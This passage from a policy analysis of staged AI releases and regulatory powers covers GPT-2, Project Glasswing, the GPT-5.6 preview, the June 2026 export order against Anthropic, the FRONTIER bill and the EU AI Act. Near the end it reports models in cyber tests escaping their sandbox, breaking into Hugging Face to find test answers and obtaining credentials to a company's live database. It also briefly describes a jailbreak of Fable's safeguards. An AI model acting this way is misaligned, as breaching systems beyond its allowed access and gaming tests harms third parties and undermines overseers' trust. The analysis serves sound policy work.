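Vetted partners also use a model differently from typical consumers. At the rate OpenAI reported in October 2025, one or two in every 1,000 ChatGPT users would show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A group of 1,000 security engineers checking code might include as many people in distress, but they would be unlikely to confide in a tool they use at work.

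If a model failed vulnerable users, the next group to get the repaired version should come from the general public, with extra monitoring and an easy way to reach a person. A month of clean results from companies would only delay testing whether the repair works for vulnerable users, even though starting with companies may feel safer.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In the best-known staged release, OpenAI published GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news articles, in order of size. The smallest version, with 124 million weights, came out in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Anyone, rather than a small group, could download each version as it came out. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI left gaps between releases to analyse risks and benefits as the models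 grew.

Four research institutions studied the unreleased full-size GPT-2 model. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of text from the three largest versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from smallest to largest. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full-size model. The Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies.

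In August, OpenAI had said that a detector might need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate to work. Its own detector reached only about 95 percent in November, but the company published the largest model anyway. It reported no strong evidence of misuse, while acknowledging that it couldn't know of every threat. OpenAI hadn't published what result would have stopped the release, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had passed.

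By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published the full-size version, and two other developers had adopted similar staged releases, so the full-size model stayed unavailable partly because rivals cooperated. Oren Etzioni, who ran one of the institutes that followed OpenAI's example, told MIT Technology Review that the gradual design was thoughtful but questioned the fanfare. The GPT-2 release shows that outside researchers can learn something useful between stages, but it is weak evidence that staging prevented harm, since there may have been little harm to prevent.

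### Project Glasswing and the head start for defenders

Giving defenders early access to a model can protect the public even if they find no faults in the model itself. They can use it to find weaknesses in their own software and repair them before attackers get a comparable tool. The first group should therefore be whoever can repair the most important systems fastest.

Anthropic chose its group this way, though as a precaution rather than under a sanction. Its launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April that Claude Mythos Preview would go to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and promised a public report within 90 days. It said it had no plans to release the model generally, because it first needed safeguards that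 could block the most dangerous outputs.

The report, an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), came out on 22 May. It gave examples of the partners' findings, which included more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in total. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to the project and predicted that many other companies would have models this capable within 6 to 12 months.

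Outsiders can't see most of the partners' repairs, because companies often fix their own products without announcing it. They can see more of Anthropic's separate search of open-source software, the freely available code that much of the internet runs on. The May figures come from Anthropic's update and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026).

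| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the code | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Finding flaws was easier than dealing with them. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write a report and design a repair, and the maintainers who design the repairs are often volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 findings.

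Critics doubt that the project achieved much. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust it without details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwhelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 repairs by November. It also reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and explains that the 217 covers entries that Anthropic's public list marks as fixed, while the 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a repair, whether or not they answered the report. The higher figure is the better measure of safety, but it still leaves seven in eight of the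 reported flaws open.

VulnCheck had also found evidence of attacks on only two of 442 published vulnerabilities that it credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but it could also mean that defenders acted before attackers did, and we can't tell which from the count. In August, the podcast Open Source Security (2026) discussed a related VulnCheck finding that reports of vulnerabilities had risen sharply but the number used by attackers had not.

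Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and the industry usually allows users about 45 more days to install the repair before publishing details, so protecting users takes roughly two months from the initial report. If a comparable open-weight model appeared about five months after Mythos Preview was announced, as Fasano and colleagues estimate, a flaw that Anthropic reported in the first three months could be repaired, and the repair installed, before then. But by November, Anthropic had reported only 13 percent of the flaws it had found, so extra reviewers would probably have protected more people than an extra month's delay.

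The delay is also harmful if reports sit in a queue. VulnCheck counted two duplicate findings in September and more than 1,600 in November. A duplicate means that someone else had already found the same flaw, and the next person to find it may not report it. An order that relies on a head start should therefore base the size of the first group on how many repairs it can make, and count repaired flaws instead of discovered ones. Companies that own the code they scan make good early members, but volunteers need money and staff before they take on more bug reports.

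### GPT-5.6 and the 13-day preview

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 customers at the request of the US government, which knew who the customers were. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described a test of whether the safeguards would limit misuse and whether legitimate customers could do normal work without too many false alarms. The company opened the models to the public on 9 July, after the Trump administration approved a wide release. According to Quartz, this went beyond the voluntary review that an executive order had set up earlier in June. The preview was a precaution, since the government had not found a fault, but it is the closest recent example of what a staged order might look like.

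Twenty organisations with 100 users each, at ten sessions per user per day, would produce 260,000 sessions in 13 days, enough for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 87,000 sessions. But the preview was better suited to finding some faults than others. OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to take actions a user hadn't asked for during coding work, although it rarely did so. Business customers might well notice that. The preview covered only the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so it could reveal little about lonely or distressed people using ChatGPT. Approved customers were also unlikely to make serious attempts to break the safeguards.

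Little is public about what anyone learned from the preview. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a back-and-forth in which federal reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve. Quartz names three senior officials who took part but none of the concerns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, kept the preview version's main risk ratings, which were high for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and below high for AI self-improvement. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI had used about 700,000 GPU hours on automated attacks against its own safeguards before the general release, but the company had given essentially the same figure on the day the preview began. The reviewers may still have won important changes that don't show up in these ratings and figures.

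CAISI, the government's testing centre, was best placed to check OpenAI's claims. It evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, but CAISI doesn't appear to have published its results. Reporters couldn't ask the early customers about their experience because OpenAI didn't name them.

Two independent groups published tests around the start of the preview. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found the model highly capable in biology when OpenAI switched off its content filters, which helps show what the filters have to contain. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how long a task a model can complete alone, couldn't settle on a figure. Its estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted the model's shortcuts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. METR disclosed that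 it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had to approve its post. Neither group reported on the customers' experience, so outsiders had almost no way to judge whether the 13 days had made the model safer.

The preview was too short to matter much as a head start. It lasted one day less than the average time to repair a serious vulnerability that Mythos Preview found.

### Whether staging should be the default

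OpenAI accepted the preview as the quickest route to a wide release but said that this kind of government process shouldn't become the long-term default. It argued that the process keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, foreign partners and people who defend computer systems. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, made a different complaint to the Associated Press: "No law. No process. No oversight" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). She was concerned that officials were choosing, company by company, who could have the newest model.

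There is a good case for delaying the general release of models with dangerous skills. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5 percent on a measure of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 74.2 percent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it considered the model's skills too dangerous, and the independent developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, judged this necessary to give the software industry time to prepare. A company that waits voluntarily risks losing customers to one that doesn't. A common rule would remove that risk, at least among companies the regulator can reach.

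OpenAI's objection is weak against a delay of 13 days but fairly strong against one of six months, especially if open-weight models catch up in the meantime. Like Saxe's complaint about Mythos, it also supports letting in more defenders early. Trahan objects to choosing customers without rules, which is a problem however short the delay. A regulator could address this by publishing the criteria for each group and the result required to open the next stage. After each stage, it could publish how much the model was used, what faults appeared and what the developer changed, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Evaluators should be able to publish under the same restriction without the developer's approval.

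An order that follows a proven fault avoids part of OpenAI's complaint, because it applies to one developer for a stated reason rather than to every new model. It can still last too long if the regulator is slow or overcautious. To prevent this, the next stage could open automatically when the review period ends, unless the regulator gives written reasons for holding it back. That would suit a fault whose harm is limited and reversible. For a model that might help someone make a pathogen, it is safer to keep the next stage closed by default, with a right of appeal if the decision is late.

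## Legal powers to narrow access and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

A regulator needs legal authority to order a staged rollout or any other restriction, and no US federal law was designed to grant it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on transferring sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. It ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it cut off access for everyone.

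### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the dispute to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

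Officials may also have tried persuasion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees, and gave no details of the security concern. The order also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its older ones running.

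On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bove puts the number of partners at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Access therefore resumed first for Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, presumably because officials could approve a short list of organisations more easily than the general public.

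The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day, 19 days after the order. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter against the reported technique. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

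### What the order kept from attackers

Anthropic's tests suggest that the order kept very little from attackers. The company found that several weaker models, among them its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Every model it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

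Anthropic had an interest in that result, but at least one outside expert agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. O'Brien reports that Stamos found no risk beyond what other public models, including Chinese ones, already pose. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

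These findings concern one technique and don't rule out that someone could have extended it to the advanced attacks that set Mythos apart. The government could not have ruled that out either on the evening of 12 June. The suspension removed the possibility for 19 days, but nobody has published evidence that an attacker was close to doing it.

The new filter, which has outlasted the suspension, blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. If 1 percent of attempts got through and each were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the occasional reply that gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. A hundred similar attempts might also stand out in the logs. The 99 percent figure doesn't cover techniques that nobody has reported yet.

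When the filter blocks a request to Fable, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in the company's tests. Unless Opus refuses, the user may still get much the same help.

The filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable already had the widest safety margin of any Anthropic model, so its filters deliberately blocked many requests that were probably innocent. Anthropic hasn't published how many more requests Fable now refuses, so outsiders can't compare this drawback with the filter's benefit. The defenders using Mythos 5 also lost access to it for at least two weeks.

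On this evidence, the order probably reduced the immediate risk only slightly. The promise of earlier government testing may matter more, since testing could reveal a weak safeguard before release. Officials could have asked for earlier testing without taking the models offline.

### The government's reasons

The government never published a full case for the order, but its officials and sympathetic lawyers have supplied most of one, starting with Anthropic's own warnings. Amodei had gone to Washington in April and, according to White House adviser David Sacks, "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks thought there was some truth in this. Only safeguards kept Fable's users from accessing skills that Anthropic itself considered dangerous. A report that someone had bypassed them was bound to look serious until experts had worked out how much the method could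 get past.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's analysis, calls a fast, sweeping suspension the conservative choice in that position, stopping the transfer first and settling the technical argument afterwards. This reasoning is sound when one possible mistake is worse than the other. Customers can resume work after a needless suspension, but nobody can take back an attack method once a foreign intelligence service has it. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal basis but accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual grounds for this fear.

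Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that a member asked about a Wall Street Journal story that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm it and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When pressed on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. The State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law did not require them to.

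A senior official also blamed Anthropic's conduct, telling Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A regulator has good reason to be firmer with a company that brushes off a warning. But Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a method that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The public record doesn't show which side failed to take the other seriously.

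Anthropic's broader objection was that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness, so no developer could release a model if one such weakness justified recalling it. Stamos said that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the order.

The government's argument was good enough to justify a few days' pause, but it became much weaker once tests showed that older models could do the same things. It also doesn't account for the order's breadth. If the worry was Chinese and Russian military intelligence, it is hard to see why a Canadian programmer or a British researcher at Anthropic had to lose access too.

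### An order to narrow that became a halt

The directive itself only limited who could use the models. As CADE notes in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), it did not order a general shutdown. It led to one because there was no way to apply that limit.

Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time. It could not have used location instead, because the order covered foreigners living in the United States. Passport checks would have worked eventually, but Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Checking 200 million people at a million a day would have taken 200 days.

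Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a customer's internal tools, sales software or autonomous agents may send requests to a model on behalf of staff of any nationality. Each customer would have had to check its employees and contractors and control which of them could reach the model, even indirectly.

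The order took effect immediately, and a mistake involving a single foreign user could have exposed Anthropic to prosecution. These conditions made a total shutdown even more likely, because a cautious company will close a service to everyone rather than risk failing to block one foreign user.

Anthropic could have imposed several narrower restrictions that Friday evening. It could probably have set Fable's filters to block nearly all security work while it studied Amazon's report. It could also have kept Fable running for selected organisations that it had already vetted. Either option would have disrupted fewer people, and the first would have directly addressed the suspected fault. The exemptions of 26 June were close to the second option. They gave access to approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and so replaced a test that Anthropic could not apply with one that it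 could.

An order to narrow access should therefore depend on something the developer can already observe, such as the account, the organisation, the feature or the type of request. If the regulator needs a new kind of check, it has to allow time to build one and specify a partial restriction to apply until then. The regulator should also protect developers that make honest mistakes while following the order, or they will shut off access entirely to be safe.

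Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a US House bill whose text is dated 13 July 2026, would require developers to build some of the controls in advance. Large providers would have to be able to suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use, as well as shut a model down. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, including slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. Such controls would have given the government better options in June, although Anthropic could not have used them to determine who was a foreign national.

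### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

The letter to Anthropic was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for exports it could otherwise make without one. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for computer chips and chip-making equipment bound for China. Greenberg Traurig describes the Anthropic order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

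Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule for exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

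A blog essay for the Harvard Law Review also raises a more basic doubt about whether a company exports anything when a foreigner prompts its model and receives a reply. Commerce's export bureau said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the customer didn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that legislators think the bureau lacks that authority now. The government could reply that the old opinions concerned ordinary software, whereas a model's answer may itself contain the technology that a foreign service wants.

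A court may not resolve this soon. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, but the government's decision to lift the controls may have left little to litigate. The 2018 Act also exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it weighed the evidence badly.

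Even if the power is lawful, it is a poor intermediate sanction because it restricts access by nationality, whatever the fault. It can't restrict an American fraudster, and it would be useless against a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice. Commerce can require a better filter as a condition of a licence or an exemption, which is roughly what happened in June, but its letter to Anthropic gave no details of the concern, so Anthropic had no clear standard for fixing it.

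### The June executive order and the unpublished framework

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which relied on cooperation. The order required agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking skills. The National Security Agency (NSA) director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".

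Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could show a covered model to the government for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models, and it contains no penalty for a developer that declines. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack.

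A White House official confirmed to reporters that the framework was ready by early August but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The administration had still not released it in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system and pointed out that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

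The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA director's role in both helping to set the threshold and judging whether a model has crossed it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the standards, since these centres already work with classified information and don't depend on AI companies for funding. It also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order contains none.

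The framework could support a staged release, but it can't serve as a sanction by itself. It applies before release, a developer can decline it, and it is triggered by a model's hacking ability, not a fault. If a developer refuses to cooperate, the government has to use another power.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER bill

The most detailed American proposal for such a power is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that US Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Most of it deals with transparency, audits and incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls it a visibility bill with "a big stick attached", referring to Section 8. That section would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

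The Secretary could confine the restriction to particular people, purposes or channels of access, or make it depend on a specified safeguard. An order might, for instance, close a model's API but leave the consumer app running, or bar security work until a new filter was in place. Every order would have to describe the conduct that created the risk, the conditions for lifting the restriction and any repair that could solve the problem, information Anthropic did not have when it switched off Fable.

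The Secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too urgent for that, the developer would get its chance afterwards. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding.

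The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would carry the burden of showing adequate evidence. A developer could also apply at any time to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. However, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A dispute as short as the one over Fable would have ended before a judge could review the evidence.

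Section 8 would also close some gaps that an order against a single developer leaves. It would bind affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped to continue the restricted activity, which could include a cloud company reselling the model. It would cover fine-tuned and merged versions, and models later trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. A foreign laboratory that secretly distilled the model would probably ignore the restriction. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could face ten years in prison.

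The threshold for using the power is very high. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which the model helps with weapons of mass destruction or cyber weapons, commits serious wrongdoing unsupervised, or evades control. A chatbot that encouraged thousands of vulnerable users to harm themselves, one at a time, would not qualify.

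Fable might not have qualified either. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and Anthropic would have argued that its competitors' models gave the same help. However, the bill's separate exclusion for public information covers only information available from a source other than an AI model of this kind. The Secretary could therefore argue that help from a competitor's model doesn't count as publicly available. It would be better for Congress to settle this before a case depends on it.

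The bill covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the government could raise this threshold but not lower it. Developers keep learning to build stronger models with less computation, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold and not be covered by Section 8.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 23 July and, as of September, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

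### A 72-hour order with a judge behind it

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would involve the courts much sooner. It would let a senior official order specific mitigations, a temporary halt or a recall, with immediate effect. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force during an expedited review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

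Had this procedure applied in June, the government would have had until Monday evening to take its evidence to a judge. Anthropic could have presented its comparison with other models as soon as it was ready, and the judge could have asked why the order covered foreigners in allied countries. But a judge may struggle to assess a new jailbreak in a few days, and the evidence may be classified. ARI tries to reduce such disputes by requiring each developer's safety framework to state in advance when the developer must stop developing or deploying a model.

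Seventy-two hours is long enough to block an obvious danger but usually not to repair a model. Under ARI's emergency power, a measure such as a user cap that lasts until the developer has fixed a fault would therefore need court extensions. For lesser problems, ARI relies on continuous government examination, binding standards and penalties.

The emergency power in Lieu's bill, by contrast, would apply only after an incident such as a loss of control, or unintended behaviour by a model that caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A jailbreak that researchers reported before anyone used it would not trigger it.

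### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Article 93 of the EU AI Act already gives the European Commission a graded power. The Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may request risk-reduction measures after its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. These measures are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that fails to carry them out up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

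Before requesting a measure, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic's promises of June 2026 came out of a similar negotiation, but they mostly depend on the company keeping its word. Under Article 93, the Commission could have made them legally binding.

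The Act doesn't define how a provider might "restrict" a model's availability. The natural reading includes partial limits, such as removing a feature or admitting only vetted customers, because the same clause lists withdrawal and recall separately, but a provider could dispute this. The Article also sets no expiry date or deadline for lifting a restriction, so a developer would be less certain than under the FRONTIER bill how long a restriction would last.

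The Act's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission therefore could not yet use Article 93 during the Fable dispute. It can now, but only for the EU market.

### Italy's ChatGPT order of 2023

Data protection authorities gained the power to restrict AI services earlier. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets them limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. On 30 March 2023, Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no adequate legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages.

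OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT throughout Italy. Here too, an order about one aspect of a service shut down the whole service, because OpenAI could not run a chatbot for Italians without processing their data. But users elsewhere were unaffected, because access is much easier to restrict by country than by nationality.

The Garante handled the restoration of access better than the US government did with Fable. On 11 April, it published a list of conditions, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to that use and ask users to confirm their age. The Garante gave it until the end of September to introduce a fuller age-verification system. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after the order, before it had met all the conditions.

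A data protection order can thus lead to detailed repairs, but only for faults that involve personal data. It could address a chatbot that leaks conversations or uses children's data unlawfully, but would be poorly suited to a model that helps people write malware. South Korea's data protection regulator used a milder measure in 2025 when it had DeepSeek suspend new downloads, although this left existing users' data exposed.

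### Which powers allow a graduated response

| Power | Trigger | Possible restrictions | Duration | Review | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Risk to national security from foreign access | Licence for access by foreigners | No fixed end | Very limited | 20 years in prison and $1 million for wilful violations |
| Executive Order 14409 | High score on a classified hacking test | None without the developer's agreement | Up to 30 days of early government access | None needed | None |
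| FRONTIER bill, Section 8 | Imminent catastrophic risk | Limits by person, purpose, channel or safeguard; suspension | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Agency hearing; court after a final order | $10 million per violation per day; 10 years in prison |
| ARI proposal | Present or imminent severe harm | Specific mitigations, halt or recall | 72 hours unless the government goes to court | Court, quickly | Government penalties |
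| AI Kill Switch bill | A serious incident that has happened | Limits by account, user or pattern of use; shutdown | No fixed end | Agency, then appeals court | $20 million a day |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Breach of duties or systemic risk | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | No fixed end | EU courts | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU data protection order | Breach of data protection law | Limit or ban on processing data | Temporary or permanent | National courts | 4% of turnover or €20 million |

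Article 93 is the only power in force that both covers moderate faults and allows several degrees of restriction. Section 8 of the FRONTIER bill better describes what an order may contain, but it would allow such graded restrictions only in emergencies. Under the bill, a developer that missed a repair deadline for a less serious fault might pay a fine and keep running the model without limits. The export-control letter is the crudest power the US government can use against an unwilling developer.

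None of these powers works like prompt corrective action, where a bank knows which ratio will bring which restriction. A severity scale for jailbreaks would help, and Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. According to Anthropic, the Fable technique would score close to zero on the first measure. A regulator could require a stricter filter for a middling score and restrict access for a high one, but it would need its own testers to check the scores.

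### The charge of company-by-company discretion

Representative Lori Trahan complained that the administration was choosing, company by company, who got the newest models, and her complaint applies to more than the GPT-5.6 preview. At Kessler's hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing open rules for everyone. ARI's blueprint describes the administration as regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. Representative Keith Self, a Republican, also asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement.

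The White House has said that release decisions rest with the companies. The executive order supports this, since it makes the framework voluntary and disclaims any licensing power. Developers may also want the arrangement, because early testing can prevent an embarrassing recall. The administration can fairly add that it had to improvise because the models' abilities had advanced faster than the law, and that it restored Fable within three weeks.

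But a company isn't entirely free to decide if refusal could bring an export-control letter. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers two weeks after the Anthropic directive. It may have agreed for its own reasons, but it had seen what could happen to a developer that didn't satisfy the government. The framework is voluntary in law but much less so in practice, so the critics are nearer the truth on this point.

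The June order was flawed because other developers could not tell from the letter which jailbreak would bring the same sanction, or what fix would end it. Singling out one company was not the flaw, since any sanction does that. Commerce could set clearer criteria without new legislation. Mayer Brown suggests that it publish a control with technical parameters for models of concern, using an existing category for newly controlled items.

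The FRONTIER bill would require the Secretary to publish final orders, with redactions, and to send Congress every emergency order within three days. The section-by-section summary from Representative Trahan's office (2026) presents Section 8 as the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would probably rule out another letter openly based on such a risk, but it might still allow one that cited foreign military intelligence, and a court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason.

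## Risks inside the developer and the pressure to fix the fault

An order that cuts off customers leaves the model running inside the developer. Staff still use it, often through software agents that carry out research with little supervision. Researchers continue to train its successors, and the weights could still be stolen from the servers that hold them. The June order against Anthropic barred the company's foreign employees from two models, but American staff could still use them.

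### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. Neither case involved a customer.

In an account published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced its models' usual refusals to measure their full hacking ability. The test environment was meant to keep the models off the internet, but they exploited an unknown flaw in it, got online and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. Another was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. The government's voluntary pre-release tests would probably have missed it too.

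According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. The earliest incident dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

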